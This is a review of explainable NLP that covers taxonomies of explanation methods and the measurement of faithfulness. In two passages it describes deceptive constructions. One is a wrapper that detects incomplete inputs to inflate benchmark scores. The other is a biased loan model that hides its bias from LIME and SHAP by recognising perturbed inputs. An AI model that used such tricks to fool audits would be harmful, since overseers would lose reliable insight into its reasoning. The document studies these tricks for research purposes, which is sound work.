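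A survey can avoid the ambiguity of "post-hoc" by choosing one meaning. Madsen and colleagues use it to mean "after training" for every method. But a trained network also computes its attention weights after training, each time it processes a text. To keep attention out of the post-hoc class, they need a second criterion, which is whether the model's architecture helps provide the explanation, so their classification depends on design as well as timing.

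Søgaard also describes a borderline case. Researchers normally train a probe on a finished model, but they could instead train it alongside the model during the last epoch, the final pass through the training data. It's unclear whether such a probe would be self-explaining or post-hoc. He says TracIn raises the same problem in practice, because it uses copies of the model saved at several points during training.

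The distinction can still be useful if its boundary is vague, and few researchers train probes this way. TracIn is a more serious problem for the timing axis. Madsen and colleagues class it as post-hoc, and they value post-hoc methods for explaining models that have already caused harm. But TracIn needs copies of the model saved during training, so it cannot explain such a model if the developers kept none.

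### Forward, backward and inductive functions

Søgaard proposes a taxonomy with two distinctions. One is between local and global methods, which he redefines, and the other is between forward and backward methods, which replaces timing. He treats an explanation method as a procedure that takes a model, with weights w, and a sample of texts. Three types of function can go into it:

1. A forward function runs the model on a text and returns the values that the layers compute. It may first change the text, for instance by deleting a word.
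2. A backward function starts from the result of a forward pass and sends gradients or relevance scores back through the network.
3. An inductive function fits a new set of parameters, v, by minimising a loss. To approximate the model with a linear one, it minimises ℓ(v(x), w(x)), which measures how far the linear model's output for a text x is from the original model's output. To train a probe, it minimises the error in predicting a property, such as part of speech, from a hidden state.

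A method is global if it contains at least one inductive function, and otherwise it is local. It is backward if it contains a backward function, and otherwise it is forward. This gives four classes, shown here with some of his examples:

| | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Attention weights, LIME, influence functions, challenge datasets | Gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |
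| Global | Probes, TCAV, clustering of representations, removal of attention heads | Removal of individual weights, networks with binary weights, sparse coding |

Here, unusually, a method counts as "global" if it involves fitting parameters, regardless of whether it explains one text or the whole model. Challenge datasets, which are collections of test cases for a particular ability, therefore count as local, even though their results describe the model in general. TCAV is hard to classify under the usual definition because researchers learn a concept from many examples but then use it to explain individual predictions. Under this definition it is global, because learning the concept involves fitting parameters.

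The definition also separates a method from its uses. For example, one can run LIME on a thousand reviews and add up the scores to see which words matter most overall. Ribeiro and colleagues built a version of this, SP-LIME, which picks a small set of texts whose explanations together cover the most important words. Madsen and colleagues list SP-LIME as a global method. Søgaard considers LIME a local method even when it is applied globally, and observes that every local method can be applied this way. Søgaard's description seems clearer, and it may explain why Das and colleagues gave LIME both labels.

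The book subdivides forward methods by whether they use a model's intermediate representations, its continuous output (vectors of numbers) or its discrete output (such as labels). With the two backward classes, this makes eight groups. Zhang (2023), in the review *Explainable Natural Language Processing, by Anders Søgaard*, counts 32 kinds of method across them.

### Is LIME local?

LIME's last step fits a linear model to the outputs for the altered texts. This step is an inductive function, and Søgaard gives linear approximation as an example when he defines the term. LIME must therefore be global by the definition in his 2022 paper, but the paper lists it as local under the name "local uptraining".

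The book defines the distinction differently. As Zhang reports, it counts a method as global only when the method cannot produce explanations without "an (i.i.d.) sample of representative instances". I.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) means that the texts are drawn independently from the same source. LIME needs only one text, from which it makes its own sample, so it is local by the book's definition. According to the paper, global methods typically require a representative sample, but its formal test is whether the method fits parameters. The two definitions therefore conflict whenever a method fits parameters to a single input, and LIME is the best-known example.

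LIME is not the only method in the wrong class. TracIn multiplies gradients for a training example by gradients for the text to be explained, and adds up the results over the saved copies of the model. It fits no parameters, so it should be local, but Søgaard lists it as global. Elsewhere in the paper he writes that all methods that explain by training examples are "necessarily local", which contradicts his placement of both TracIn and representer point selection. (Representer point selection does refit the model's last layer, so "global" is at least what his definition implies.)

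Søgaard's forward-backward distinction has a similar problem with influence functions. He calls them forward, but the formula in Madsen and colleagues' survey combines the gradient of the loss on the explained text with the gradient of the loss on a training example. Computing either gradient takes a backward pass, so influence functions should be backward.

Most of these are errors in applying the definitions, and moving the methods to other cells would correct them. For LIME, the definition itself needs to change, and adding the book's condition about representative samples would be enough to make LIME local. Søgaard presents unambiguous classification as an advantage of his definition, but these examples suggest that even he finds it difficult to achieve.

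Reviewers of the book did not raise these problems. Zhang calls the taxonomy clear-cut, consistent and inclusive, and praises it for covering methods that researchers had not previously thought of as explanations, such as pruning, which removes weights from a network to simplify it. Zhang also describes a common mistake in earlier taxonomies, sorting methods by what their explanations look like, which Søgaard calls the "method-form fallacy". The book places methods that find influential examples in both a chapter on global methods and one on local methods, and Zhang describes both chapters without remarking on the overlap.

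Chrysostomou is equally favourable in his 2022 review, also titled *Explainable Natural Language Processing*, and calls the book brilliant. He reports that Søgaard shows two methods from the same period to be identical, which is good evidence for Søgaard's claim that researchers duplicate one another's work when they lack a common framework. He also notes that Søgaard acknowledges some gaps in the book, including contrastive explanations, which explain why a model gave one output instead of another. In summarising the local-global distinction, he says only that a local method can explain individual instances. That is close to the ordinary meaning of "local" and omits the condition about representative samples, the new part of Søgaard's definition.

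### Can only global methods be unfaithful?

Søgaard makes six observations about the classes in his taxonomy. One of them is that only global methods can be unfaithful. The argument is short:

1. A method is faithful if its inductive functions reach a loss of zero, which means that whatever it fits matches its target exactly.
2. A local method has no inductive functions.
3. A local method therefore has no loss that could be above zero, so it cannot be unfaithful.

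A global method fits its parameters to a sample of texts and, like any trained model, will usually make some errors on new ones. Its expected loss, ε, limits how faithful it can be. Søgaard calls such a method at best "epsilon-faithful", and only for texts from the same distribution as the sample.

The conclusion about local methods follows from the premises, but it depends on defining faithfulness very narrowly, as how well a fitted model matches its target. This is closer to what Guidotti and colleagues call fidelity than to faithfulness in the usual sense. A probe that identified every adjective correctly would be perfectly faithful in Søgaard's sense, even if the film-review classifier never used that information. This can happen in practice: Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode linguistic features that are irrelevant to their task.

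Søgaard defends the observation by saying that local methods only read their quantities off the model and do not try to simulate anything. He concedes in a footnote that people can misinterpret these quantities, which makes the observation much less interesting. Suppose that the attention weight on "best" is 0.6. The network did compute this number, but a user who sees it in a heat map will probably conclude that "best" was largely responsible for the classifier's 0.91. Someone still has to test that conclusion, whether the possible error is called unfaithfulness or misinterpretation.

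LIME is also hard to classify. Its linear model may fit the original model badly, which makes the loss greater than zero. Søgaard lists LIME as local, so either the list is wrong or at least one local method can be unfaithful, contrary to the observation. Luo and colleagues name LIME among the methods whose faithfulness has traditionally been a concern, so a definition that exempted it would be of little use.

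Søgaard also observes that no method in one class can be equivalent to a method in another, because the classes use different functions. If so, researchers looking for hidden duplicates can save time by searching within each class. However, different calculations can give the same result. For example, a simple classifier might add up a fixed weight for each word in a review. The gradient for a word's presence is that word's weight, and LIME can recover the same weight by fitting its linear model, although the gradient method is backward and LIME is forward. The two methods give different results for most neural networks, so they aren't equivalent in general, but the example shows that using different functions is not enough to rule out an equivalence.

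### Should a method have only one place?

Speith found many of the same conflicts in his 2022 review of eleven papers, but he recommended a different solution. He identified four ways of building a taxonomy:

- The functioning-based approach sorts methods by how they extract information, for example by perturbing the input or by using the structure of the network.
- The result-based approach sorts them by what they produce, such as importance scores, surrogate models or examples.
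- The conceptual approach uses separate dimensions, including scope, timing and whether a method is model-agnostic.
- The mixed approach combines elements of the others.

He thinks each approach is useful to different people. People inventing a method need to know how existing ones work, while those choosing one for an application probably care more about what users will see.

Some of the conflicts that Speith found are only apparent. Between them, the papers place LIME under surrogate models, explanation by simplification, and feature importance. "Simplification" is another name for building a surrogate, and the weights of LIME's surrogate are importance scores, so all three labels are correct. The different labels may well confuse newcomers, but they don't reflect a disagreement about what LIME does.

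In other cases, the surveys seem to disagree. McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as based on perturbation and integrated gradients as based on gradients. Samek and Müller classify DeepLIFT as using the network's structure and integrated gradients as using perturbation. Both methods compare the input with a neutral baseline, which resembles a perturbation, and both send information backward through the network. Each label is therefore partly right for both methods, and the classification depends on which aspect is emphasised.

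Speith is most critical of the mixed approach. Its taxonomies typically put four categories side by side: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. LIME arguably belongs in all four, even though they look like alternatives. Two of the papers also exclude visual and local explanations from the model-specific methods. He points out that there is no basis for this, since gradient-based methods often explain a single output and can display the result as a heat map.

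Speith proposes keeping the conceptual dimensions and adding functioning, result and output format as separate ones. A method can have more than one value on many of these dimensions. LIME, for instance, would have both "surrogate model" and "feature relevance" as results. Speith also suggests a database of methods and a decision tree to help people choose among them.

Søgaard would object to the dimensions for result and output format, because he thinks the form of an explanation does not belong in a taxonomy of methods. That is reasonable if the purpose is to prove things about whole classes of methods, which requires few categories and no overlap, but less so for someone choosing a method, because a doctor and a software engineer may need the same information in different forms.

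Speith's scheme still wouldn't settle how to classify attention, because it keeps the timing dimension on which Danilevsky et al. and Lyu et al. disagree. A database could at least record attention as both self-explaining, because the network computes the weights during the prediction, and post-hoc, because a researcher interprets them afterwards.

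## What makes an explanation faithful, and how is that tested?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Classifying attention as both "self-explaining" and "post-hoc" would describe how researchers obtain the weights, but not whether the weights are faithful, which has to be tested separately. Researchers don't have a neural network's true reasons to compare an explanation with, so each test relies on an assumption about what a faithful explanation would look like. Tests based on different assumptions often give conflicting results.

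### Faithful or only convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often evaluated explanations without saying whether they were testing faithfulness or plausibility. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The judge will assume the explanation describes the model's reasoning, so a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

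An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

They proposed five guidelines for evaluating faithfulness:

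- Say explicitly whether you are evaluating faithfulness or plausibility.
- Do not ask people to judge the quality of the explanations. If they knew how the model worked, they wouldn't need an explanation.
- Do not rely on correct answers supplied by people. A method should also be able to explain mistakes, such as the classifier's verdict on "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama".
- Do not trust claims that a model is inherently interpretable. Test its explanations like any others.
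- Do not infer faithfulness from how well users perform with the explanations.

The guideline about inherently interpretable models undermines the use of the distinction between self-explaining and post-hoc methods to decide which explanations to trust. A sentence that a self-explaining classifier writes alongside its output of 0.91 may have no connection to that number, whereas a gradient, though post-hoc, is calculated exactly from the network that produced the output. Danilevsky and colleagues' counts imply that at least 18 of their 36 papers on self-explaining methods offered no formal evidence that their explanations were good in any sense.

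### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers had instead devised their own tests, which Jacovi and Goldberg traced to three assumptions:

- The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
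- The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently.

Of the model assumption's two claims, only the claim that identical reasoning produces identical predictions is safe. The converse, that identical predictions imply identical reasoning, would require a faithful method to give the same explanation for any two models that always agree, a requirement known as implementation invariance. Lyu and colleagues reject this requirement because different sorting algorithms compute the same function. One may repeatedly swap neighbouring items while another merges sorted halves, and a faithful explanation should describe these procedures differently.

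This objection doesn't affect the converse claim, that identical reasoning leads to identical predictions. If a surrogate model disagrees with the classifier about a review, it can't be following the same process. Low fidelity is therefore evidence of unfaithfulness, even though high fidelity doesn't prove faithfulness.

The linearity assumption is doubtful for language. In "not bad", the effect of "not" depends on the word after it. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledged that criticism of this assumption was justified, but many tests of feature attribution rely on it.

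Jacovi and Goldberg also objected that researchers typically used the tests to find a case in which a method failed, then concluded that the method was unfaithful. Such cases will always exist, because every explanation simplifies the model. They wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others. They left how to measure this to future research.

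### Measuring faithfulness by deleting words

One popular approach deletes the words that an explanation presents as important and records how the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into two standard measures. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. If r is the rationale, y the label that the model predicted and x the full text, the measures are:

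comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r only)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it shows that the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is also good, since it shows that the rationale alone nearly preserves the prediction.

Suppose the rationale for the comedy phrase is "best". In this invented example, the probability of "positive" falls from 0.91 to 0.55 when "best" is removed, and is 0.85 when "best" is the only word. Comprehensiveness is then 0.91 − 0.55 = 0.36, and sufficiency is 0.91 − 0.85 = 0.06. "Best" alone gives nearly the same probability as the full phrase, but the model still predicts "positive" from the other words.

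Feature attribution gives every word a score, so someone has to decide how many words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averaged the results. They also scored random rankings of the words for comparison. For one classifier of film reviews, they found:

| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with human rationales (higher is better) |
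|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME scored best on both measures of faithfulness, but its explanations matched human judgments only slightly better than random scores did. Attention matched human judgments best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods. An evaluation that mixed plausibility with faithfulness would have hidden this difference.

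DeYoung and colleagues did not apply the two measures to models that select a rationale and then classify the text from it. They considered such models inherently faithful because the classifier receives only the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against this kind of exemption. Knowing which words the classifier received doesn't reveal how it used them, or why the selector chose them.

### Six kinds of test

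Lyu and colleagues divide existing tests of faithfulness into six kinds, of which erasure is only one example.

Axiomatic tests check whether a method has properties that any faithful method should have. For instance, if researchers replace a model's weights with random numbers, the explanations should change. Failing such a test counts against a method, but passing doesn't prove that it is faithful. Another proposed property is that the word scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a neutral baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods that guarantee this by design pass the test trivially.

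Tests of predictive power use an explanation to predict what the model will do with new inputs. The most rigorous version derives the prediction directly from the explanation, which is possible if the explanation is a set of rules. Otherwise a person or a second model has to make the prediction. The main danger is leakage, where an explanation reveals the label without describing the model's reasoning, as in "the review is positive because it sounds positive". When a person makes the prediction, a failure may mean only that the explanation was hard to understand. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies this approach to the explanations that language models write about themselves, and finds that they help to predict the models' behaviour.

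Robustness tests check that similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations. They rely on the prediction assumption, which Lyu and colleagues dispute. An image classifier might recognise one cat by its body and a nearly identical cat by its ears, and a faithful method should then explain the two predictions differently. The tests are also harder to apply to language, because words can't change by imperceptible amounts as pixels can. Unstable explanations may be harder to understand, but they aren't good evidence that a method is unfaithful.

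Perturbation tests, such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency, alter parts of the input and show directly how the model's output responds. However, using them means assuming that words contribute independently and that the altered text is a fair test of the model. Lyu and colleagues' most fundamental objection is that these tests treat one explanation method, deleting words, as the ground truth for judging the others. This may partly explain LIME's good results on ERASER, since LIME also works by leaving words out.

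White-box tests compare an explanation with a known answer. Researchers can create a known answer by randomly labelling film reviews as positive or negative, then changing every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A model that beats chance on these reviews must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation should highlight them. Researchers can also test explanations of a model that people can already read, such as a decision tree. Both tests use simplified problems, so a method that passes them may still fail on ordinary ones.

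Tests of human perception measure plausibility, or whether an explanation matches people's own reasons for an answer. They could measure faithfulness only if models reasoned as people do.

Lyu and colleagues recommend the axiomatic, predictive and white-box tests, preferably in combination, and would exclude human predictors from the predictive tests. They advise caution with perturbation tests, which are among the most widely used. Researchers have paid particular attention to two problems with perturbation tests.

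### Texts that nobody would write

Deleting "best" from the comedy phrase leaves "the year's and most unpredictable comedy". The classifier has probably never seen such a phrase, so its confidence might drop because the text is strange rather than because "best" was important. Hooker and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in image models by also deleting the supposedly important pixels from the training data and retraining the model. The retrained models were still fairly accurate with 90% of the input missing, which suggests that much of the drop in earlier tests came from the unusual inputs. However, this method tests the retrained model rather than the original one that needed explaining.

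Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought that this argument missed the main problem. For a given model, the deletion certainly caused the drop. But a model's response to unfamiliar text depends partly on chance, such as its random initial weights, whereas people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data.

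One example is a classifier that learns to label single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a neutral placeholder and compares the classifier's outputs before and after. The placeholder never appeared in the training data, so the classifier's output for it is largely arbitrary. Every importance score depends on that output.

Their remedy is to also train the model on incomplete texts. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept between 5% and 50% of the words, chosen at random. This reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, but changed the erasure scores considerably. In one comparison, they used random search to find the sets of words with the best scores. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of the best sets fell from 0.56 for ordinary models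 to 0.32 for models trained this way. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, sufficiency worsened from −0.02 to 0.15.

Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make good scores easier to obtain. That is probably right, but the comparison doesn't fully establish it, because a model trained on inputs with missing words may really depend less on any particular word, which would also lower comprehensiveness. The remedy also requires control over training, so an outside auditor can't apply it to a finished model.

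*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds a similar remedy into its definition of faithfulness. Word scores must predict the effects of a specified set of input changes within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for those changes. Researchers can check both conditions, so "inherently interpretable" becomes a testable claim, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted. However, under this definition, no explanation based on deleting words can be faithful to a model trained only on complete texts.

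### Better scores for the same explanations

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how easily this can happen to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They exploited the fact that incomplete texts are easy to recognise, and built a wrapper around an ordinary classifier:

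1. A detector judges whether the input is a complete text, a rationale alone, or a text without its rationale. In the last two cases it also identifies the label that the rationale supports.
2. If the text is complete, the wrapper returns the original classifier's output.
3. If the input is a rationale alone, the wrapper gives its label a probability of 1.
4. If the rationale is missing, the wrapper gives that label a probability of 0.

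For the comedy phrase, comprehensiveness would rise to 0.91 − 0 = 0.91 and sufficiency would improve to 0.91 − 1 = −0.09. These are the best possible scores for an output of 0.91. A user who enters complete reviews would see the same predictions and highlighted words as before.

On ERASER's film reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's accuracy. For randomly highlighted words, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.65. LIME, the best method without the wrapper, scored only 0.38. Sufficiency improved much less on these reviews, since the original classifier was already confident when given only the rationale.

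The wrapper is a deliberate trick that changes the model's behaviour on incomplete texts. It makes comparisons between models unreliable, because a higher leaderboard score may reflect how a model handles incomplete texts, which its users will never enter. The wrapper doesn't show that the measures wrongly rank two explanations of the same unmodified model.

### Do the measures agree?

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compares six measures of faithfulness, all based on removing words. One example uses four sets of word scores for the review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's scores ranked last on sufficiency but first on another measure, the share of words that must be removed before the predicted label changes.

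Chan and colleagues compared measures of faithfulness by their diagnosticity, which is how often a measure rates a more faithful explanation above a less faithful one. They used random word scores as the less faithful explanations, and scores from LIME and other established methods as the more faithful ones. For a BERT classifier, diagnosticity was about 77% for comprehensiveness and about 74% for sufficiency. The lowest was 8%, for a measure based only on whether deleting the highest-scoring word changes the label. The label rarely changes after one deletion, so this measure usually gives both explanations the same score.

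Based on these results, Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. However, rating established methods above random scores is a low standard, and both measures failed to do so about a quarter of the time. The comparison also assumes that established methods are more faithful than chance, which is part of what the measures are meant to test.

Even these two measures can conflict. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a second explanation of the comedy phrase highlights "unpredictable comedy", and that the probability is 0.40 without these words and 0.70 with only these words. This explanation scores better than "best" on comprehensiveness (0.51 against 0.36) but worse on sufficiency (0.21 against 0.06).

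*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error when word scores are used to predict how the output will change. If a method gives "best" a score of 0.30 and deleting the word lowers the probability by 0.36, the squared error is 0.06², or 0.0036.

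They argue that these conflicts are more than measurement errors, because the general idea of faithfulness leaves open what an explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs test that claim, and how to combine the results. They think the intended use should guide these choices. For example, lenders in the United States must give the principal reasons when they refuse someone credit. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting justified only some of the choices in it. On this view, calling an explanation "faithful" means little unless one also names the measure and says why it suits the purpose.

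Measures also disagree on free-text explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two yes/no measures to explanations from four language models on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The measures gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate for individual models ranged from 36% to 54%.

### Models whose reasons are known

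A stronger check uses models whose reasons the researchers have arranged in advance. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) created data with nothing to learn. In one dataset, each text was a random sequence of 20 full stops and commas with a random label. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT as classifiers, ten times each, and applied six attribution methods. No position or symbol should have stood out across thousands of texts, but the top-ranked symbols followed systematic patterns. With ModernBERT, simple gradients strongly favoured the start of the text, while integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas.

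The classifiers may cause part of this pattern, since a model can respond to the first symbol even if doing so doesn't help. But different methods gave different patterns for the same classifier, so at least some methods must have added their own bias.

*InterpBench* (2024), by contrast, tests methods on models whose mechanisms are already known. Researchers trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms through particular internal components, so they can check whether a method identifies the right components. Because the models are tiny and each performs only one algorithm, a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model, but success on them is weaker evidence that it will.

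Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used altered models to test measures of faithfulness. They made pairs of language models that give the same answer for different reasons, mainly by supplying altered facts in the prompt. In one version Rihanna is a researcher, and in the other a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only to the first. For that version, a good measure should score this explanation higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer."

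One study tested seven measures of faithfulness for free-text explanations on four tasks, using two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. Guessing would score 0.50, and no measure beat that in all eight combinations of task and model. The most reliable measure, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, was significantly better than guessing in five of the eight. No measure was significantly better than guessing on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

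Two of the measures scored close to zero throughout. They give only yes/no results, so they often rate both explanations the same, as the worst measure in Chan and colleagues' study did. When Zaman and Srivastava used changes in probability instead, every measure they tried this on improved, with one score rising from 0.008 to 0.824.

However, the models' actual reasons were not always certain. Zaman and Srivastava checked their alterations by testing whether each model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. On a task about analogies between cities and countries, the models did so less than half the time. Some of the poor scores on that task may therefore come from failed alterations rather than from bad measures.

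## How were the axes rebuilt around faithfulness?

Tests of faithfulness give conflicting results too often for anyone to sort explanation methods into faithful and unfaithful ones. Lyu and colleagues, who made faithfulness the theme of their survey, instead grouped methods by how they work and then discussed the reasons to trust or doubt each group. The grouping hardly changed between the September 2022 preprint and the 2024 journal version, which covers over 110 methods. Most later surveys still classify methods by scope and timing, although large language models fit both axes poorly.

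### What a model knows and why it predicts

Lyu and colleagues left out probes because they wanted to explain why a model makes a prediction, not what knowledge it encodes. They compare this distinction to the one linguists draw between competence and performance. People know rules that would allow a sentence with endless embedded clauses, but nobody can utter one.

Some of the research that Lyu and colleagues include examines both what information a model encodes and whether the model uses it. In one experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues gave a language model the sentence "The man that they see ___ here", where the missing verb should be "is". They first found how the model's hidden states encode whether a word lies inside the clause "that they see". They then altered the hidden state at the gap, as if the gap were inside that clause. The model became more likely to choose "are" over "is",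 which is evidence that it uses this information.

Other studies in the survey stop at the first stage. Karpathy and colleagues, for example, found a neuron that becomes active inside quotation marks. This finding concerns what the network represents, so by Lyu and colleagues' own distinction it seems to belong with the work the survey left out.

### Six properties and five families

Lyu and colleagues describe explanation methods by six properties. Three are the familiar axes of time (post-hoc or built-in), access (black-box or white-box) and scope (local or global). The other three are:

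- The unit of explanation is what the explanation refers to, such as words, training examples, neurons or concepts.
- The form of explanation is how it looks to the reader, for instance as scores, a picture or a sentence.
- The target audience may be developers, other researchers, companies checking that they comply with regulations, or end users.

Separating an explanation's unit from its form is less common, but the distinction helps describe a heat map, which uses the word as its unit and a picture as its form.

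They then sort the methods into five families, mostly by mechanism. Applied to the comedy phrase from the film reviews, the families work as follows:

- Similarity-based methods search for training examples whose hidden states are close to those of the phrase.
- Analysis of model-internal structures examines neurons or attention weights while the classifier reads the phrase.
- Backpropagation-based methods start from the output of 0.91 and send gradients or relevance scores back to the words.
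- Counterfactual intervention changes something, such as the word "best" or the value of a neuron, and measures the effect on the output. LIME and SHAP belong here because they run the classifier on altered copies of the phrase.
- Self-explanatory models either have a structure that people can follow or generate an explanation as well as a label.

The families have the following properties:

| Family | Unit | Form | Scope | Access | Time |
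|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based | Training examples or concepts | Importance scores | Local | White-box | Post-hoc |
| Model-internal structures | Input features and how they interact | Pictures or importance scores | Either | White-box | Post-hoc |
| Backpropagation-based | Input features and how they interact | Pictures or importance scores | Local | White-box | Post-hoc |
| Counterfactual intervention | Input features, examples or concepts | Importance scores | Either | Either | Post-hoc |
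| Self-explanatory | Input features, examples or concepts | Importance scores, sentences or causal graphs | Either | White-box | Built-in |

Lyu and colleagues left the audience out of the table because it depends on the task and the particular method. The "unit" column also omits neurons, although two of the families include studies of them.

### Terms that mix properties

The six properties were meant partly to clear up confusing terms. Lyu and colleagues complain that some taxonomies present "example-based", "local" and "global" as three alternatives. "Example-based" describes the unit of an explanation, while the other two describe its scope, so a method can be both example-based and local. For example, a method might explain the comedy phrase by pointing to an earlier rave review.

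The practice continues despite their criticism. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) divides post-hoc methods into these three classes. It lists counterfactuals as example-based, although a counterfactual for the comedy phrase would also be local because it would explain a single prediction.

The term "saliency method" causes a different problem. Researchers often use it to mean a gradient-based method, but it describes only a unit (input features) and a form (importance scores). Importance scores appear in every row of the table, and Lyu and colleagues point out that every family includes methods that could be called saliency methods. Two heat maps of the comedy phrase may look alike even though one shows gradients and the other shows how the output changed when each word was removed.

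### What the families add to the axes

The five families are hard to tell apart on the older axes. Timing separates only self-explanatory models from the rest, and access separates only counterfactual intervention. Similarity-based and backpropagation-based methods have the same timing, access and scope, but the first might return a list of old reviews and the second a score for each word.

Grouping by mechanism also shows which methods are likely to fail together. Slack and colleagues built a model that could, for example, decide loan applications purely by race or gender. A second component detected applications with missing or altered details, and the model decided those using only harmless information. LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of the application, so their explanations made the model look unbiased. A simple gradient is also post-hoc, but it is computed from the original application,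 so this trick doesn't affect it.

The families can also separate methods that produce the same kind of explanation. Nearest-neighbour search and influence functions both return training examples. Lyu and colleagues put nearest-neighbour search in the similarity family and influence functions under counterfactual intervention, because influence functions estimate what would have happened without a given example. They seem to have classified influence functions by what they estimate rather than how they are calculated, since influence functions use gradients and would fit equally well with the backpropagation-based methods.

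The "time" column is the least reliable part of the table. Lyu and colleagues define "built-in" as simultaneous with the prediction, but their self-explanatory family includes predict-then-explain models. These models choose a label first and justify it afterwards, so by that definition they should be post-hoc. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the models resemble post-hoc methods and have the same weakness, because the prediction doesn't depend on the explanation.

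The opposite error occurs among the similarity-based methods, which the table lists as post-hoc. One of them, by Wallace and colleagues, replaces a classifier's last layer with a nearest-neighbour search, so the neighbours determine the predicted label. Another is SelfExplain, which Lyu and colleagues themselves call self-explanatory. The table therefore fairly summarises what is typical of each family, but readers can't rely on it alone to classify a particular method.

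### Why there is no ranking

Lyu and colleagues decline to say which family is most faithful. They consider such a verdict "impractical and unjust" because the methods within each family vary so much.

Methods in the backpropagation-based family seem to differ in faithfulness. Guided BackPropagation can produce clear pictures of the parts of an image a classifier supposedly uses even when the network's weights are random, so the pictures seem to have little to do with the network's decisions. Layer-wise relevance propagation did well in a test on text. When researchers deleted the words with the highest relevance scores from correctly classified texts, accuracy fell faster than when they chose words by simple gradients or at random.

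Self-explanatory models vary just as much. A neural module network turns a question into a short program and then runs it. For "Are there more donuts than bagels in the image?", the program might count the donuts, count the bagels and compare the totals. The program is easy to read, but each step is a small neural network, and developers usually train the steps together using only the correct final answers. The "compare" step could therefore learn to produce the answer without using the counts. Subramanian and colleagues found failures of this kind. Training the intermediate steps directly made them more faithful but reduced accuracy. Other self-explanatory models write a Python program and leave an ordinary interpreter to run it. This guarantees that the answer follows from the program, but people may still be unable to tell why the model wrote that program.

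Lyu and colleagues discuss how far the idea behind each family of methods aims at faithfulness and how often researchers have tested for it, but they don't rank the families. Counterfactual methods have the strongest record of testing, while researchers have rarely tested similarity-based methods for faithfulness. This helps users choose where to start. But faithfulness is not one of the six properties in the new classification, so users still have to look up the evidence for each method separately, as they did with the old one.

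### Models that explain themselves but remain opaque

The contrast between readable structures and generated explanations also underlies a classification by Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation*. They were interested in programs that score machine translations. Older programs of this type count matching words and are easy to understand, while newer ones use neural language models and agree better with human judgments. Leiter and colleagues divide models, rather than explanation methods, into three categories:

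- Interpretable models, such as decision trees and linear regression, are readable throughout. The whole model serves as a global explanation, and local explanations come with its predictions.
- Models that are explainable by design give a local explanation of each prediction, but their own workings remain opaque. One example is a pair of neural networks in which the first extracts a rationale and the second predicts the label from it.
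- Black-box models give only a prediction, so researchers need a separate post-hoc method to explain them.

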